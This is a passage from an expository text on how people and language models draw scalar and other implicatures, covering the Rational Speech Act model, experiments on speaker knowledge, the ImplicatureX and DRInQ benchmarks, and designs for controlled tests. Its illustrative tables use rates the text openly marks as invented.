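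The manner results are the strongest reason not to call ChatGPT a default model in Levinson's sense. In Levinson's theory, the M heuristic, which covers unusual descriptions, produces default inferences just as the Q heuristic behind "not all" does. A model with his defaults should therefore have taken Ethan's description as criticism after either question. Instead, context affected ChatGPT most where the description was oddest. The experiment suggests, at most, a default for scalar words alone.

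### A minimal version of the test

These experiments suggest a small design that avoids most of their problems.

1. **Write 40 scenes and keep each one constant up to the last question.** For example, a team releases its software only when every test passes, the program that runs the tests has been broken all morning, and Dana has just read the complete results. Include all of this in every version, so that only the question differs. Use several scalar words across the scenes.

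2. **Write four questions for each scene, with one fixed reply.** A colleague asks Dana "Did all the tests pass?", "Did any of the tests pass?", "Can we release?" or "Is the test program working again?", and she replies "Some of the tests passed." The first and third questions make "not all" relevant, and the others do not. The last two contain neither "all" nor "any". They are there because of the objection to the reading experiment by Breheny and colleagues, that the word "all" in a question may help readers without any implicature.

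3. **Start a new conversation for every answer.** Zondervan's participants carried their readings over from one story to the next, and a model that can see its earlier answers may do the same. For the human comparison, show each person only one kind of context.

4. **Ask what the speaker meant, in two directions.** "Does Dana mean that at least one test failed?" makes "yes" the enriched answer, and "Does what Dana means leave it open that every test passed?" makes it "no". Use the same format for people and models. In *Social Context Modulates Tolerance for Pragmatic Violations*, a study on people, social context affected yes/no judgments of sentences like "Some elephants are mammals" but not graded ones, so a rating scale on one side and yes/no answers on the other could create a difference by themselves.

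5. **Repeat everything with "only some" and with "all" in the reply.** The enrichment rate should be near 100% for "only some" and near 0% for "all" after every question. If it isn't, the model is misreading the task or responding to the question alone.

6. **Spend the budget on scenes before repetitions.** Suppose the true effect of context varies between scenes with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and rates are around 50%. Ten answers to each of 40 scenes then give a margin of error of about 11 points on the average change between two contexts. Forty answers to each of ten scenes cost the same and give a margin of about 20.

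The following rates are invented, and each averages the two directions of the question in step 4.

| Question before Dana's reply | "Some", people | "Some", model | "Only some", model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Did all the tests pass?" | 82% | 85% | 98% |
| "Did any of the tests pass?" | 45% | 50% | 97% |
| "Can we release?" | 76% | 54% | 97% |
| "Is the test program working again?" | 44% | 50% | 96% |

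Between the first two questions, the model's rate drops by 35 points, close to the human drop of 37. Between the other two, people's rate differs by 32 points, but the model's differs by only four, well within the margin of error. An experiment that used only the first two questions could therefore wrongly suggest that the model uses context as people do. The "only some" column rules out a general effect of the questions on the answers. This model enriches "some" when a speaker has just said "all", but not when it would have to infer that a team waiting to release needs to know about every test.

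## Changing what the speaker knows

In the test design above, Dana had always read the complete results. Suppose instead that she has read only half of them. A colleague asks "Did all the tests pass?" and she again replies "Some of the tests passed." The epistemic step is now unsupported, so a listener who reasons about what Dana knows should infer "not all" less often.

This comparison is a stricter test than changing the question because the question and the reply both stay the same, so a model cannot get it right by noticing that somebody has just said "all". A model that infers "not all" by default, habitually reads the reply literally, or relies on a prior belief that test runs usually contain a failure would produce the same rate regardless of what Dana has read.

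### The Rational Speech Act model

The Rational Speech Act model describes mathematically how a listener infers the facts from a speaker's words by assuming that the speaker chose them to be informative. *Knowledge and Implicature* (Goodman and Stuhlmüller, 2013) adapted the model to speakers who have seen only part of the facts.

Suppose there are three apples and $s$ of them are red. The speaker has looked at $a$ apples, found that $o$ of those were red, and says $w$ ("none", "some" or "all"). The listener knows $a$ but not $o$. The model starts from a literal interpretation, $P_{\text{lex}}(s \mid w)$, which spreads probability evenly over the states in which $w$ is true. "Some" is true when one, two or three apples are red, so each of those states gets probability 1/3, while "all" gives probability 1 to the state with three red apples.

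The speaker prefers words that would give a literal listener a high probability for the true state. If she is unsure of the state, she averages over what she considers possible:

$$P_{\text{speaker}}(w \mid o,a) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{P(s \mid o,a)}[\ln P_{\text{lex}}(s \mid w)]\big)$$

The rationality parameter $\alpha$ sets how reliably she picks the best word. Since the listener does not know what she observed, he averages over the possible observations and then applies Bayes' rule:

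$$P_{\text{speaker}}(w \mid s,a) = \sum_o P_{\text{speaker}}(w \mid o,a)\,P(o \mid a,s)$$

$$P_{\text{listener}}(s \mid w,a) \propto P_{\text{speaker}}(w \mid s,a)\,P(s)$$

Let $\alpha$ be 1 and let zero, one, two and three red apples be equally likely beforehand. Suppose first that the speaker has seen all three apples. She then chooses words in proportion to $P_{\text{lex}}(s \mid w)$. If one or two apples are red, she always says "some" because it is the only true word. If all three are red, "all" scores 1 and "some" scores 1/3, so she says "some" with probability (1/3)/(4/3) = 1/4. When the listener hears "some", the weights for one, two and three red apples are therefore 1, 1 and 1/4. These add up to 9/4, so the listener gives three red apples a probability of (1/4)/(9/4) = 1/9.

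If she sees only two of the three apples and both are red, the third may not be, so "all" could be false. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, she avoids any word with even a small chance of being false, and she says "some". She also says "some" if only one of the two is red. If neither is red, the third still might be, so she can't safely say "none", "some" or "all", and we assume she stays silent.

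The remaining step is to calculate how often she says "some" in each state. With three red apples, she always sees two red ones, so she says it with probability 1. With two red apples, she always sees at least one, so the probability is also 1. With one red apple, she misses it a third of the time, so the probability is 2/3. These add up to 8/3, so the probability of three red apples is 1/(8/3) = 3/8.

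| Red apples | Chance of "some" if she saw three | Chance of "some" if she saw two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Probability of three red after "some" | 1/9 | 3/8 |

The literal meaning of "some" alone gives a probability of 1/3 that all three apples are red. Hearing "some" from the informed speaker lowers this to 1/9, while hearing it from the partly informed speaker raises it slightly, to 3/8. If the speaker has looked at only one apple, "some" just means that this one was red, and the same calculation gives 1/2. Making the speaker more rational affects only the informed case. At $\alpha = 3.4$, the value that Goodman and Stuhlmüller fitted to their data, 1/9 falls to about 1/87, but 3/8 stays the same because "some" is still the only word that the partly informed speaker can be sure is true.

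### Laura's letters

In their first experiment, Goodman and Stuhlmüller gave 50 online participants short scenarios. In one, Laura's company receives letters that "almost always" contain checks, and three letters have arrived today. Laura says that she has looked at one, two or all three of them, and that some of the letters have checks inside. Participants divided $100 in bets among the possible numbers of letters with checks. The high base rate matters because, if checks were rare, participants might bet little on three even without drawing the implicature.

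When Laura had looked at all three letters, participants bet much less on three checks than on two. When she had looked at only one or two letters, those bets did not differ reliably.

Not everyone accepted that Laura was ignorant. Participants also bet on whether she knew the exact number, and put an average of $93 on "yes" when she had looked at three letters, $35 when she had looked at two and $27 when she had looked at one. They may have thought she had another source of information. The main analysis kept only trials where participants put at least 70% of this bet on the expected answer. Judging by the reported degrees of freedom, that left 32 of 50 trials for one letter and 29 for two, which is a lot of data to drop because of participants' own answers. But a second analysis restored the dropped trials and took each participant's beliefs about Laura into account, and the model's predictions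 still correlated at 0.95 with the average bets across this experiment and the next.

The second experiment, with 50 participants, replaced "some" with number words. In the key case, Laura has looked at two of the three letters and says that one of the letters has a check. If she had found two checks she would have said "two", so there cannot be three, but the unopened letter could hold a second. Participants bet more on one than on three, and no more on one than on two. Laura's incomplete knowledge removed the inference "not two" but left "not three" in place, which would not happen if it simply cancelled all implicatures.

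The basic effect is robust. *Scalar Implicature is Sensitive to Contextual Alternatives* (Zhang, Bergen and colleagues, 2023) replicated it in four preregistered experiments. Participants rated how probable it was that not all the items had the property. When the surrounding sentences contained no number words, the average rating was 61% to 65% for a fully informed speaker and 40% to 45% for one who had seen only part of the set. The gap was 17 to 22 points, so the speaker's knowledge affected the strength of the inference but did not fully determine whether participants drew it.

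The gap narrowed to between 10 and 15 points when the speaker also used number words elsewhere, although this change was statistically reliable in only two of the four experiments. The Rational Speech Act model predicts this narrowing. If the speaker in the apple example can also say "one", "two" or "three" (each meaning "at least" that many), she will often say "two" when she has seen two red apples. Saying "some" then suggests that she saw fewer, and the probability of three red apples falls from 3/8 to 3/11. That probability hardly changes when the speaker is fully informed. It is therefore worth checking prompts for stray number words.

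### What a default theorist can reply

Bets and ratings come at the end of interpretation, so a default theorist can say that participants inferred "not all" and then cancelled it once they considered what Laura knew. In *Speaker Knowledge Influences The Comprehension Of Pragmatic Inferences*, Bergen and Grodner (2012) used self-paced reading to examine the timing of the inference. Participants read about speakers who should know whether "all" was true, like the compiler of the investment report in the first section, or who merely might know. The speaker's knowledge affected the inference immediately. This knowledge had no effect when the text stated the same meanings literally, so a general difficulty with poorly informed speakers does not explain the result.

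An immediate effect of what the speaker knows counts against a default that always arises first and is cancelled later. It counts less against Levinson's procedure with Gazdar's bucket, where context already in the bucket can keep an implicature out. In brain recordings, Spychalska and colleagues found a late response in people who inferred "not all" only from informed speakers. They attribute it to checking whether the speaker knew enough, but cancelling a default might produce the same response.

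The bucket procedure has a different weakness, which shows up in participants' answers. It blocks an implicature only when something contradicts it. Suppose the implicature is that Laura knows that not all the letters have checks. If she has looked at only one letter, she can't know this, because the letter she saw must have a check. If she has looked at two, she may know it, because one of them may have been empty. A strict version of the procedure should therefore keep "not all" when Laura has seen two letters, but participants in that case showed no reliable preference for two checks over three. To fit the data, the default has to lapse whenever the listener has no good reason to think the speaker is informed. Such a default predicts the same final answers here as the context-driven account.

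People do not always allow for a speaker's ignorance either. Spychalska and colleagues describe an experiment by Dieuleveut and others with two card players, one of whom could see only some of the cards. When every card was a heart, participants judged in up to 45% of responses that this player "cannot say" that some of the cards were hearts. This fits the grammatical view, on which "some" can mean "only some" whatever the speaker knows. Participants may also have worried that she would mislead the other player, who might think she had seen every card. In either case, a model does not differ from people just because it sometimes reads an ignorant speaker's "some" as "only some".

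### What models do with the speaker's knowledge

There is little evidence on language models. In *Does GPT-3 read between the lines?*, Trott tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on the single scenario about Laura. Kou and colleagues cover their own speaker-knowledge scenarios briefly in an appendix.

Trott's follow-up questions are worth copying, though GPT-3 is now only of historical interest. Trott varied how many letters Laura had looked at and whether she said "some", "all" or "none", and took one answer per version with the randomness turned off. After "some", GPT-3 answered that two letters had checks, however many Laura had looked at. It had answered three before she said anything, so a prior belief that some letters had no checks cannot explain the answer of two.

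Trott then asked whether Laura knew exactly how many letters had checks. When the prompt stopped before her sentence with "some", "all" or "none", GPT-3 answered correctly for all three levels of access. With that sentence included, it answered "yes" in only two of nine versions, both with Laura saying "all". GPT-3 could thus use the information about Laura, but its reading of "some" did not depend on it. Trott compares this reading to a stored meaning of "some but not all".

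However, one answer per version is a coarse measure. GPT-3 could have given "two" a probability of 95% when Laura was informed and 51% when she wasn't, and the output would have been the same. That pattern would have been fairly similar to people's, since they bet about equally on two and three when Laura was uninformed.

Newer models showed a related gap between having information and using it. Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025), in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about remarks such as "It cost $10,000", said of a kettle. The models' expectations about prices correlated with people's at about 0.9, but their interpretations correlated at only 0.37 to 0.53. Including one worked example of Rational Speech Act reasoning in the prompt raised the latter correlation to 0.56 to 0.60. Prompts that mentioned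 only part of that reasoning helped about as much, so the improvement is not evidence that the models carried out the full calculation. The experiment did not vary what the speaker knew.

Kou and colleagues varied what the speaker knew in 50 new scenarios. A panel with doctoral-level training reviewed 24 of them and judged "some" misleading in all 12 where the speaker had checked everything, and fine in all 12 where she had not. The gap between models' enrichment rates for fully and partly informed speakers was close to zero in the Qwen3 and OLMo models, and 4.2 points in Qwen3-32B with thinking on. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which had a gap of 84 points at low reasoning effort and 62.5 at high effort.

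The small gaps are hard to interpret without the rates they were calculated from. Thinking makes Qwen3-32B read most sentences with "some" literally, so it may resemble the invented model C, whose implicature rate was too low to fall much.

Kou and colleagues count the result for gpt-oss-120b as support, from one model, for the view that implicatures arise by default and thinking cancels them. On that view, more thinking should reduce enrichment for both kinds of speaker, whereas the competing prediction was that it would widen the gap between them. The gap did not widen, but a narrower gap could also mean that enrichment rose for ignorant speakers. At low effort, the gap was 84 points, so the model enriched for ignorant speakers at most 16% of the time. It did little thinking in that condition, so if it cancelled a default, it did so quickly.

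We also can't tell from these figures whether gpt-oss-120b uses the speaker's knowledge more or less than people do. The panel agreed on its labels through discussion, so the labels confirm that the scenarios work but don't measure how often ordinary listeners would choose each one.

### Three levels of knowledge

Most of these tests compare an informed speaker with an uninformed one. Goodman and Stuhlmüller's three levels of speaker knowledge are more useful for testing a model, because a strict bucket then yields a separate prediction about the final answer.

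| | Saw one of three | Saw two of three | Saw all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, cancelled only by contradiction | Literal | Enriched | Enriched |
| Default that lapses if the speaker may be uninformed | Literal | Literal | Enriched |
| Context-driven account | Literal | Mostly literal | Enriched |
| "Not all" stored with "some" | Enriched | Enriched | Enriched |
| Literal habit | Literal | Literal | Literal |

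The experimenter should ask what the speaker knows in a separate conversation, using the story up to but not including the scalar sentence, because that sentence changed GPT-3's answer. If the model answers that Laura has seen every letter, its "not all" reading is reasonable and the scenario needs rewriting. A version with "only some" should yield "not all" whether Laura has looked at two letters or three. It is a poor control when she has looked at only one, because she could not know that the "only some" sentence was true.

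The second and third rows of the table differ only in how a model reaches its answer. An experimenter can tell them apart by stating what Laura has seen before she speaks, then forcing the model to answer at successive points in its thinking trace. If the gap in answers between the informed and partly informed Laura starts near zero and widens to 50 points, the model probably drew the implicature in both cases and then withdrew it for the partly informed Laura. If the gap is already 50 points at the first of these points in the trace, Laura's knowledge had shaped the model's reading before the trace began.

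## Removing the sentence and cancelling the inference

A model with a prior that test runs usually contain a failure may answer that not all the tests passed, whatever the speaker said. To check for this, an experimenter can delete the scalar sentence and see whether the model still gives that answer to the same question. The experimenter can also keep the sentence, add a remark such as "In fact, all of them did", and see whether the answer changes. A claim that a model computes implicatures by default requires both controls, because a default inference must come from the sentence and must disappear when the speaker cancels it.

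### Deleting the premise

The idea of deleting the sentence comes from natural language inference, a task in which a program is given a premise and a hypothesis and labels the hypothesis as following from the premise, contradicting it or doing neither. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) used ten datasets to test programs given only the hypothesis, on the grounds that an interesting inference should depend on both sentences. On SNLI, a large dataset built from image captions, such a program scored 35 points higher than always giving the most common answer.

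A model that scores well without the premise may still use the premise when it has one. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, rewrote the context of 600 examples so that the correct answer changed while the sentence to be judged stayed the same. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" is false if the premise describes her walking an ox through a green field, but true if it describes the ox carrying her across the Sahara. RoBERTa, a small model, was right 75% to 90% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of change, and 42% of the time for the other. Later results are mixed. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) found that whether models rely on only part of the input depends on the task and the data. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large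 Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, found no sign that 12 language models relied on the answer choices alone when they also had the question.

### The ImplicatureX dataset

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues applied both controls to implicature. Their dataset, ImplicatureX, has 271 items, each with an implicature and a remark that cancels it.

| Type | Items | Source | Example of an implicature |
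|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, all with "some" | 46 | Recorded telephone calls | "Some places nail them for tax" suggests that not all do |
| Discourse | 31 | *Wall Street Journal* articles | Growers have bred Fuji apples to age as well as Granny apples, which suggests that Fuji apples last as long |
| Synthetic conversational | 144 | Two-line dialogues from earlier datasets | "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks" suggests that the listener could do it |
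| Natural conversational | 50 | Recorded telephone calls | "We're close to the golf course" suggests that the speakers golf near home |

The scalar sentences come from the calls Degen used. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues describe ImplicatureX as the first dataset of its kind. However, a 2024 Japanese report by 小方, 藤後 and colleagues, *会話の含みの取り消し可能性に着目した大規模言語モデルの評価*, had already tested whether models change their interpretation of a sentence when a different context cancels its implicature. The models did this less well than people.

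In ImplicatureX, each model read an item and a proposed interpretation, such as "Some, but not all, places nail them for tax", and judged it true or false. The model's "belief" in a conclusion $b$ is the probability it gives to "True". For open models, the experimenters read this probability directly, and for OpenAI's models they used the share of "True" among ten answers. In both cases they balanced the order of the two options. With $c$ for the context, $u$ for the utterance and $u^{\times}$ for the cancelling remark, the model recognizes an implicature if

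$$P(b \mid c,u) > P(\neg b \mid c,u)$$

and recognizes a cancellation if

$$P(b \mid c,u,u^{\times}) < P(b \mid c,u).$$

A belief update requires the model to accept a conclusion and then cancel it on the same item. A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 therefore counts as an update, but so does a fall from 0.9 to 0.89. A fall from 0.4 to 0.1 counts only as a cancellation, because the model never accepted the conclusion.

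For comparison, 90 people rated how likely the conclusions were on a scale from 1 to 7, with five people rating each version of an item. Nobody saw an item both with and without its cancelling remark. By the experimenters' measure, people recognized 100% of scalar implicatures, 90% of discourse ones, 91% of synthetic conversational ones and 78% of natural ones.

These human figures are too generous to be a standard for over-interpretation. People "recognized" an implicature if their average rating was above their own usual level, and half of the test items they rated contained a cancelling remark, which lowered that level. In the practice trials, they were also asked to try again if they rated an uncancelled implicature unlikely or a cancelled one likely. This may be why they scored 100% on "some", even though Degen had found many weak implicatures in sentences from the same calls.

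### Perfect scores without the sentence

The experimenters tested 28 model configurations from five families: Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-5. To measure prior belief, they removed the context and the utterance and asked each model whether the conclusion was true. Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and seven other configurations, including some of the smallest, accepted all 46 scalar conclusions.

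Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues suggest that this control may show how far models have memorized "not all" as the meaning of "some". A simpler explanation is that a model can accept "Some, but not all, places nail them for tax" from general knowledge, because such a cautious statement is true of almost anything. The statement also includes "but not all", so the model doesn't have to infer it from "some". People might well accept the statement too, but the experimenters report no human ratings without the utterance.

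Qwen 2.5 72B accepted all 46 conclusions with the sentence restored, just as it had without it. A test that used only the condition with the sentence would have found a perfect enrichment rate. On its own, that rate would not have shown that the model drew the inference by default or because the conversations supported "not all", since both accounts concern what a listener infers from an utterance. The result also doesn't show that the model ignored "some". The sentence might have been enough to produce the inference in a model with no prior belief, just as Srikanth and Rudinger's model used premises that it could often have done without.

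### Subtracting the baseline

An obvious correction is to subtract the score without the utterance from the score with it.

| Model and items | With the utterance | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, scalar | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, scalar | 96% | 100% | −4 |
| GPT-5.4, discourse | 90% | 39% | +52 |
| GPT-5.4 with thinking, synthetic conversational | 81% | 44% | +36 |

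The correction works well for the discourse items. GPT-5.4 accepted 12 of the 31 conclusions without the passage and 28 with it, so the passage clearly affected its answers. On the scalar items, Qwen 2.5 72B already scored 100% without the utterance and context, so adding them could not raise its score. The −4 for Llama 3.3 70B is a difference of two sentences, which could come from the experimenters rewording the question when they removed the utterance. They also removed the context, so even a large difference would not show which of the two mattered. A better test for a default would keep the context and remove only the scalar sentence.

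Comparing probabilities sometimes helps with a ceiling effect. If the probability a model assigns to "not all" rises from 0.70 to 0.95, both results count as recognition, so the difference in scores is zero, even though the odds have risen about eightfold, from 7:3 to 19:1. This doesn't help if the model already gives "True" a probability of almost 1, or answers "True" in ten samples out of ten.

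Subtraction has another weakness, which affects models well below the ceiling. The literal meaning of "some" also changes what a listener should believe. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, therefore measure the implicature against what the listener would believe if she took the utterance literally, and not against what she believed beforehand. For a state of the world $s$, the pragmatic contribution of an utterance $u$ is

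$$\text{Info}(s,u) = P(s \mid u) - P(s \mid u \text{ is literally true}).$$

Suppose a model assigns a 20% probability to no students having passed, 50% to some but not all, and 30% to all. Its probability for "not all" is then 70%. The literal meaning of "Some students passed" rules out only the case where none passed, which lowers the probability of "not all" to 50/80, or 62.5%. If the model's probability for "not all" after the sentence is 80%, the implicature has added 17.5 points, but subtracting the original 70% gives only 10.

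The error goes the other way if the experimenter asks about "some but not all", as the ImplicatureX prompts do. Belief in "some but not all" starts at 50%, so simple subtraction gives 30 points, of which 12.5 come from the literal meaning.

An experimenter can estimate the literal baseline by replacing "some" with "at least one", although "at least" can itself suggest an unsure speaker.

### Sentences that go against expectation

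The better way to avoid a ceiling effect is to choose scenes where the model expects "all". One such scene comes from *Wonky worlds*, a 2015 paper by Judith Degen and colleagues. John throws 15 marbles into a pool, and Kevin, who watched, says "Some of the marbles sank." Marbles sink, so before Kevin speaks, almost everyone should expect that all 15 sank. People still tended to infer from his sentence that some had not.

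The standard Rational Speech Act model underestimates this inference. Suppose the listener is 95% sure beforehand that all the marbles sank, the speaker takes this into account, and the rationality parameter is 1. If all of them did sink, "some" would lead a literal listener to the truth with probability 0.95 and "all" with probability 1, so the speaker says "some" with probability 0.95/1.95, or about 0.49. If some floated, "some" is her only true option. After hearing "some", the listener's belief in "not all" is

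$$\frac{0.05 \times 1}{0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.49} \approx 0.10.$$

The implicature doubles the listener's belief in "not all", but only to 10%. To bring the model closer to people's judgments, Degen and colleagues let the listener doubt her background knowledge. When she hears something so odd, she may decide that the pool or the marbles are unusual.

Expectations can also conflict with an implicature when the sentence has no scalar word. Cremers, Wilcox and Spector (2022), in *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework*, discuss a couple, Mary and Peter, who usually go out together. If someone asks which people on a list came to the show and hears "Mary did", the couple's habits suggest that Peter came too, while the answer suggests that he did not. In their experiment, prior beliefs influenced how people understood such answers, but the answers never conveyed that both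 had come. The models of interpretation that best fitted the results included a built-in mechanism like the silent "only" of the grammatical view.

The following invented rates show how the choice of scene affects what an experimenter can learn about one and the same model.

| What the model has read | Believes not all students passed | Believes not all marbles sank |
|---|---|---|
| The scene alone | 96% | 4% |
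| The scene and "At least one did" | 95% | 4% |
| The scene and "Some of them did" | 98% | 60% |

"Some" adds three points to the literal baseline in the exam example and 56 in the marble example, so only the marble example shows that the model draws an inference from the word. To test whether it does so by default, the experimenter still has to vary the question or what Kevin saw. If the model's rate stays at 4% after "some", the result is ambiguous. The model may not have drawn the implicature, or it may have drawn it but given physics more weight than Kevin's statement. Asking what Kevin meant, as well as what happened, would help to distinguish these cases.

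### Cancelling the inference

Models handle cancellation well when the implicature comes from "some". After remarks such as "I think they all do that now", Qwen 3 32B lowered its belief in "not all" on 98% of the scalar items, and GPT-5.4 with thinking did so on 93%. Some models did much worse, the lowest being Qwen 3 4B without thinking at 30%. Most of these failures disappeared when the experimenters used a blunter remark, such as "In fact, all of them showed up". Qwen 3 4B then reached 87%, and Llama 3.3 70B rose from 76% to 98%.

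The results look much worse on the 50 natural-conversation items. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 kept its belief after 96% of irrelevant remarks but updated it after only 32% of cancelling ones (34% in their detailed results, with thinking on). They conclude that current models are better at maintaining beliefs than at changing them.

The two percentages measure different things. A model scores on keeping a belief if it stays on the same side of 50%, even if it never accepted the conclusion. Qwen 3 0.6B scored 100% without accepting any conclusion in the whole dataset. A model must first recognize the implicature to score on updating. GPT-5.4 with thinking recognized only 22 of the 50, and its belief fell in 17 of those 22.

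| | Scalar: recognized | Scalar: recognized, then lowered | Natural: recognized | Natural: recognized, then lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 100% | 78% | 72% |
| Qwen 3 32B, thinking | 93% | 91% | 42% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 83% | 80% | 44% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 72% | 60% | 36% |

Qwen 3 32B with thinking lowered its belief in 20 of the 21 natural implicatures that it recognized, a slightly higher proportion than people did. Its main difficulty was recognizing implicatures rather than cancelling them. Llama 3.3 70B had trouble with both.

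The "irrelevant" remarks are also flawed on scalar items. The experimenters drew them at random from the cancelling remarks of other items of the same type, so a sentence with "some" could be followed by a remark about "all". This may be why GPT-5.4 with thinking kept its answer on only 83% of the scalar items, compared with 96% of the natural ones.

Successful cancellation is compatible with both accounts. The experimenters gave each model the utterance in one prompt and the utterance with its cancelling remark in another, so a lower belief in the second prompt does not show whether the model withdrew the inference or never drew it. A model with only a prior belief would also lower that belief when told that all of them did. Kou and colleagues looked for the withdrawal itself in thinking traces, which are discussed in the section on thinking time.

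Cancellation is more useful for checking whether "not all" has become part of the meaning of "some" for a model. If it has, the model should call "Some students passed; in fact, all of them did" a contradiction. A small fall in the ending's probability does not settle this, so the experimenter should separately ask the model whether the speaker has contradicted herself. The ending "in fact, none of them did" can serve as a comparison, since it is a real contradiction. A model that calls only that ending a contradiction is treating "not all" as an implicature.

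## Over-reading when no scalar word is present

A timid guest asks a host sitting beside an open window, "Don't you feel cold?" The guest probably wants the host to close the window. In another scene, the same question could be an offer to turn on the heater. The request to close the window is a particularized implicature, so it is not a default on either account. If a model reads too much into such a question, the cause must be something other than a default, most likely a misjudgment of how strongly the scene supports a hidden meaning.

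### One question in several scenes

*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) keeps the wording of a question fixed and changes only the scene. For example, a father who sternly asks his daughter "Have you done your homework?" while she is playing a video game is telling her to stop, but a panicked student who asks her classmates the same question is implying that she hasn't done hers.

GPT-4o expanded 30 hand-picked questions into 300 and wrote scenes and interpretations for them. For each scene, a model chose among five interpretations: the one GPT-4o had written for that scene, the question's ordinary meaning without any scene, and three that GPT-4o had written for other scenes. Sixty-two annotators did the same task. Arai and Ren kept the 819 items on which at least four of five annotators agreed and treated the annotators' choice as correct, even where it differed from the interpretation GPT-4o had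 written for the scene.

On a harder subset of 400 items, twelve models scored between 45% (GPT-5 Nano) and 67% (OpenAI's o3), while people averaged 88%. The gap is partly due to how the items were selected. Arai and Ren chose the hard items because annotators had tended to disagree with models or with GPT-4o's intended answer. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82%. If the human average comes from the same annotators whose agreement decided which items to keep, it could not have been below 80%.

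Arai and Ren describe two recurring errors, one of which is that a model sometimes attributes ill intent to a speaker. In one scene, an older sibling "confidently" asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this to mean "I will help you, don't worry," but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Neither reading depends on the word "some."

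At other times, a model gives a detail too much weight. In one example, a parent who ignored a child's earlier request for louder music asks, with a sheepish expression, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People understood this as an ordinary request. A model chose "I apologize for not considering your love for music" as the meaning, apparently because of the parent's expression.

Both answers are over-interpretations, but only the second adds a hidden meaning where people found none. In the grocery scene, people also inferred something beyond the literal question, an offer of help, but the model chose a harsher implicature than the scene supports.

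Arai and Ren conclude that many errors come from committing too strongly to inferred meanings. They give examples of the two errors but don't count them. The answer options also favour this conclusion, because at least three of the four wrong options in every item are implicatures. A model that picked wrong options at random would therefore appear to over-read at least three times in four.

The scenes may also encourage the second error. Arai and Ren told GPT-4o to make the speaker's intention obvious, so it added details such as the sheepish expression. A reader of a one-sentence story can reasonably assume that the writer mentioned an expression because it matters. A model that gives the expression a lot of weight may correctly identify what GPT-4o intended but misjudge what a listener in the room would infer.

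### Telling a misjudged scene from a fixed reading

An experimenter can find the source of a harsh reading by removing parts of the scene. The table uses invented numbers to show how often people and two models choose the harsh reading, "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

| What they read | People | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sibling's question alone | 3% | 4% | 52% |
| The scene without "confidently" | 4% | 7% | 55% |
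| The full scene | 8% | 58% | 56% |

Model D misjudges the scene. One adverb raises its rate by 51 points, compared with four points for people. Model E gives the harsh reading about equally often with or without a scene. This looks like a default, but the model might instead associate siblings with unkindness, or choose that answer because of its wording. The experimenter can test the first alternative by replacing the question with a neutral remark such as "We're nearly home" and checking whether the model still gives a contemptuous reading. She can test the second by offering the same answers after a question that plainly calls for a different answer.

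An older experiment on roundabout wording shows why the second check matters. *Manner implicatures in large language models* (Cong, 2024) tested seven models, all now out of date, on pairs such as "The intruders caused the victims to die" and "The intruders killed the victims." The first sentence suggests indirect killing, and the second suggests direct killing. Cong compared the surprisal of the two readings after each sentence. When each sentence was scored separately, the models were right 45% to 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Cong then required a model to favour the right reading after both sentences of a pair. Most models scored close to zero on this test, while guessing would give 25%.

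The reason is that the models usually favoured the same reading after both sentences in a pair. GPT-Neo, a small open model, favoured the "indirect" reading after both in 99% of pairs. In a test that used only the roundabout sentences, it would have appeared to draw the implicature almost every time. With sentences such as "I had the ability to fix it", which suggests that the speaker didn't, GPT-Neo favoured the literal reading throughout. Such a test would have made it seem to enrich one kind of sentence by default and take the other literally, when its choice hardly depended on which sentence in the pair it was given. This is not true of every newer model, since context strongly affected ChatGPT 5.2's answers to oddly phrased remarks in Ginige Batlle and Rohde's experiment.

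Arai and Ren also tried to correct the errors with instructions. In one prompt, they told models to be generous about the speaker's intentions, and in another, not to infer anything from a detail unless it was clearly relevant. In a third, they had models consider the question's plain meaning, then the scene, then the speaker's intention. Such prompts raised GPT-5 Nano from 41% to 73% on the full set and GPT-5 Mini from 71% to 81%, but had little or no effect on larger models.

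The third prompt helped most, so the small models may have had trouble with the task itself as well as with avoiding over-reading. The larger models didn't improve. If their threshold for accepting hidden meanings were merely too low, a warning against over-reading should have helped. They may instead differ from people in which details they treat as important, which a general warning can't correct.

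### "If" and "only if"

Conditionals are an intermediate case between scalar words and the guest's question. "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" usually suggests that you won't get the money unless you mow the lawn, although the sentence doesn't rule out earning it some other way. Linguists call this strengthening of "if" to "only if" conditional perfection. Because it is tied to a particular construction, it could be a default, but psychologists disagree about whether it is. In *Already Perfect*, Evcen and Barner contrast the view that listeners start from the logical meaning with the view that they start from "only if" and return to the logical meaning when the context requires it. Some conditionals aren't strengthened at all. "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" means that there is pizza whether or not you are hungry.

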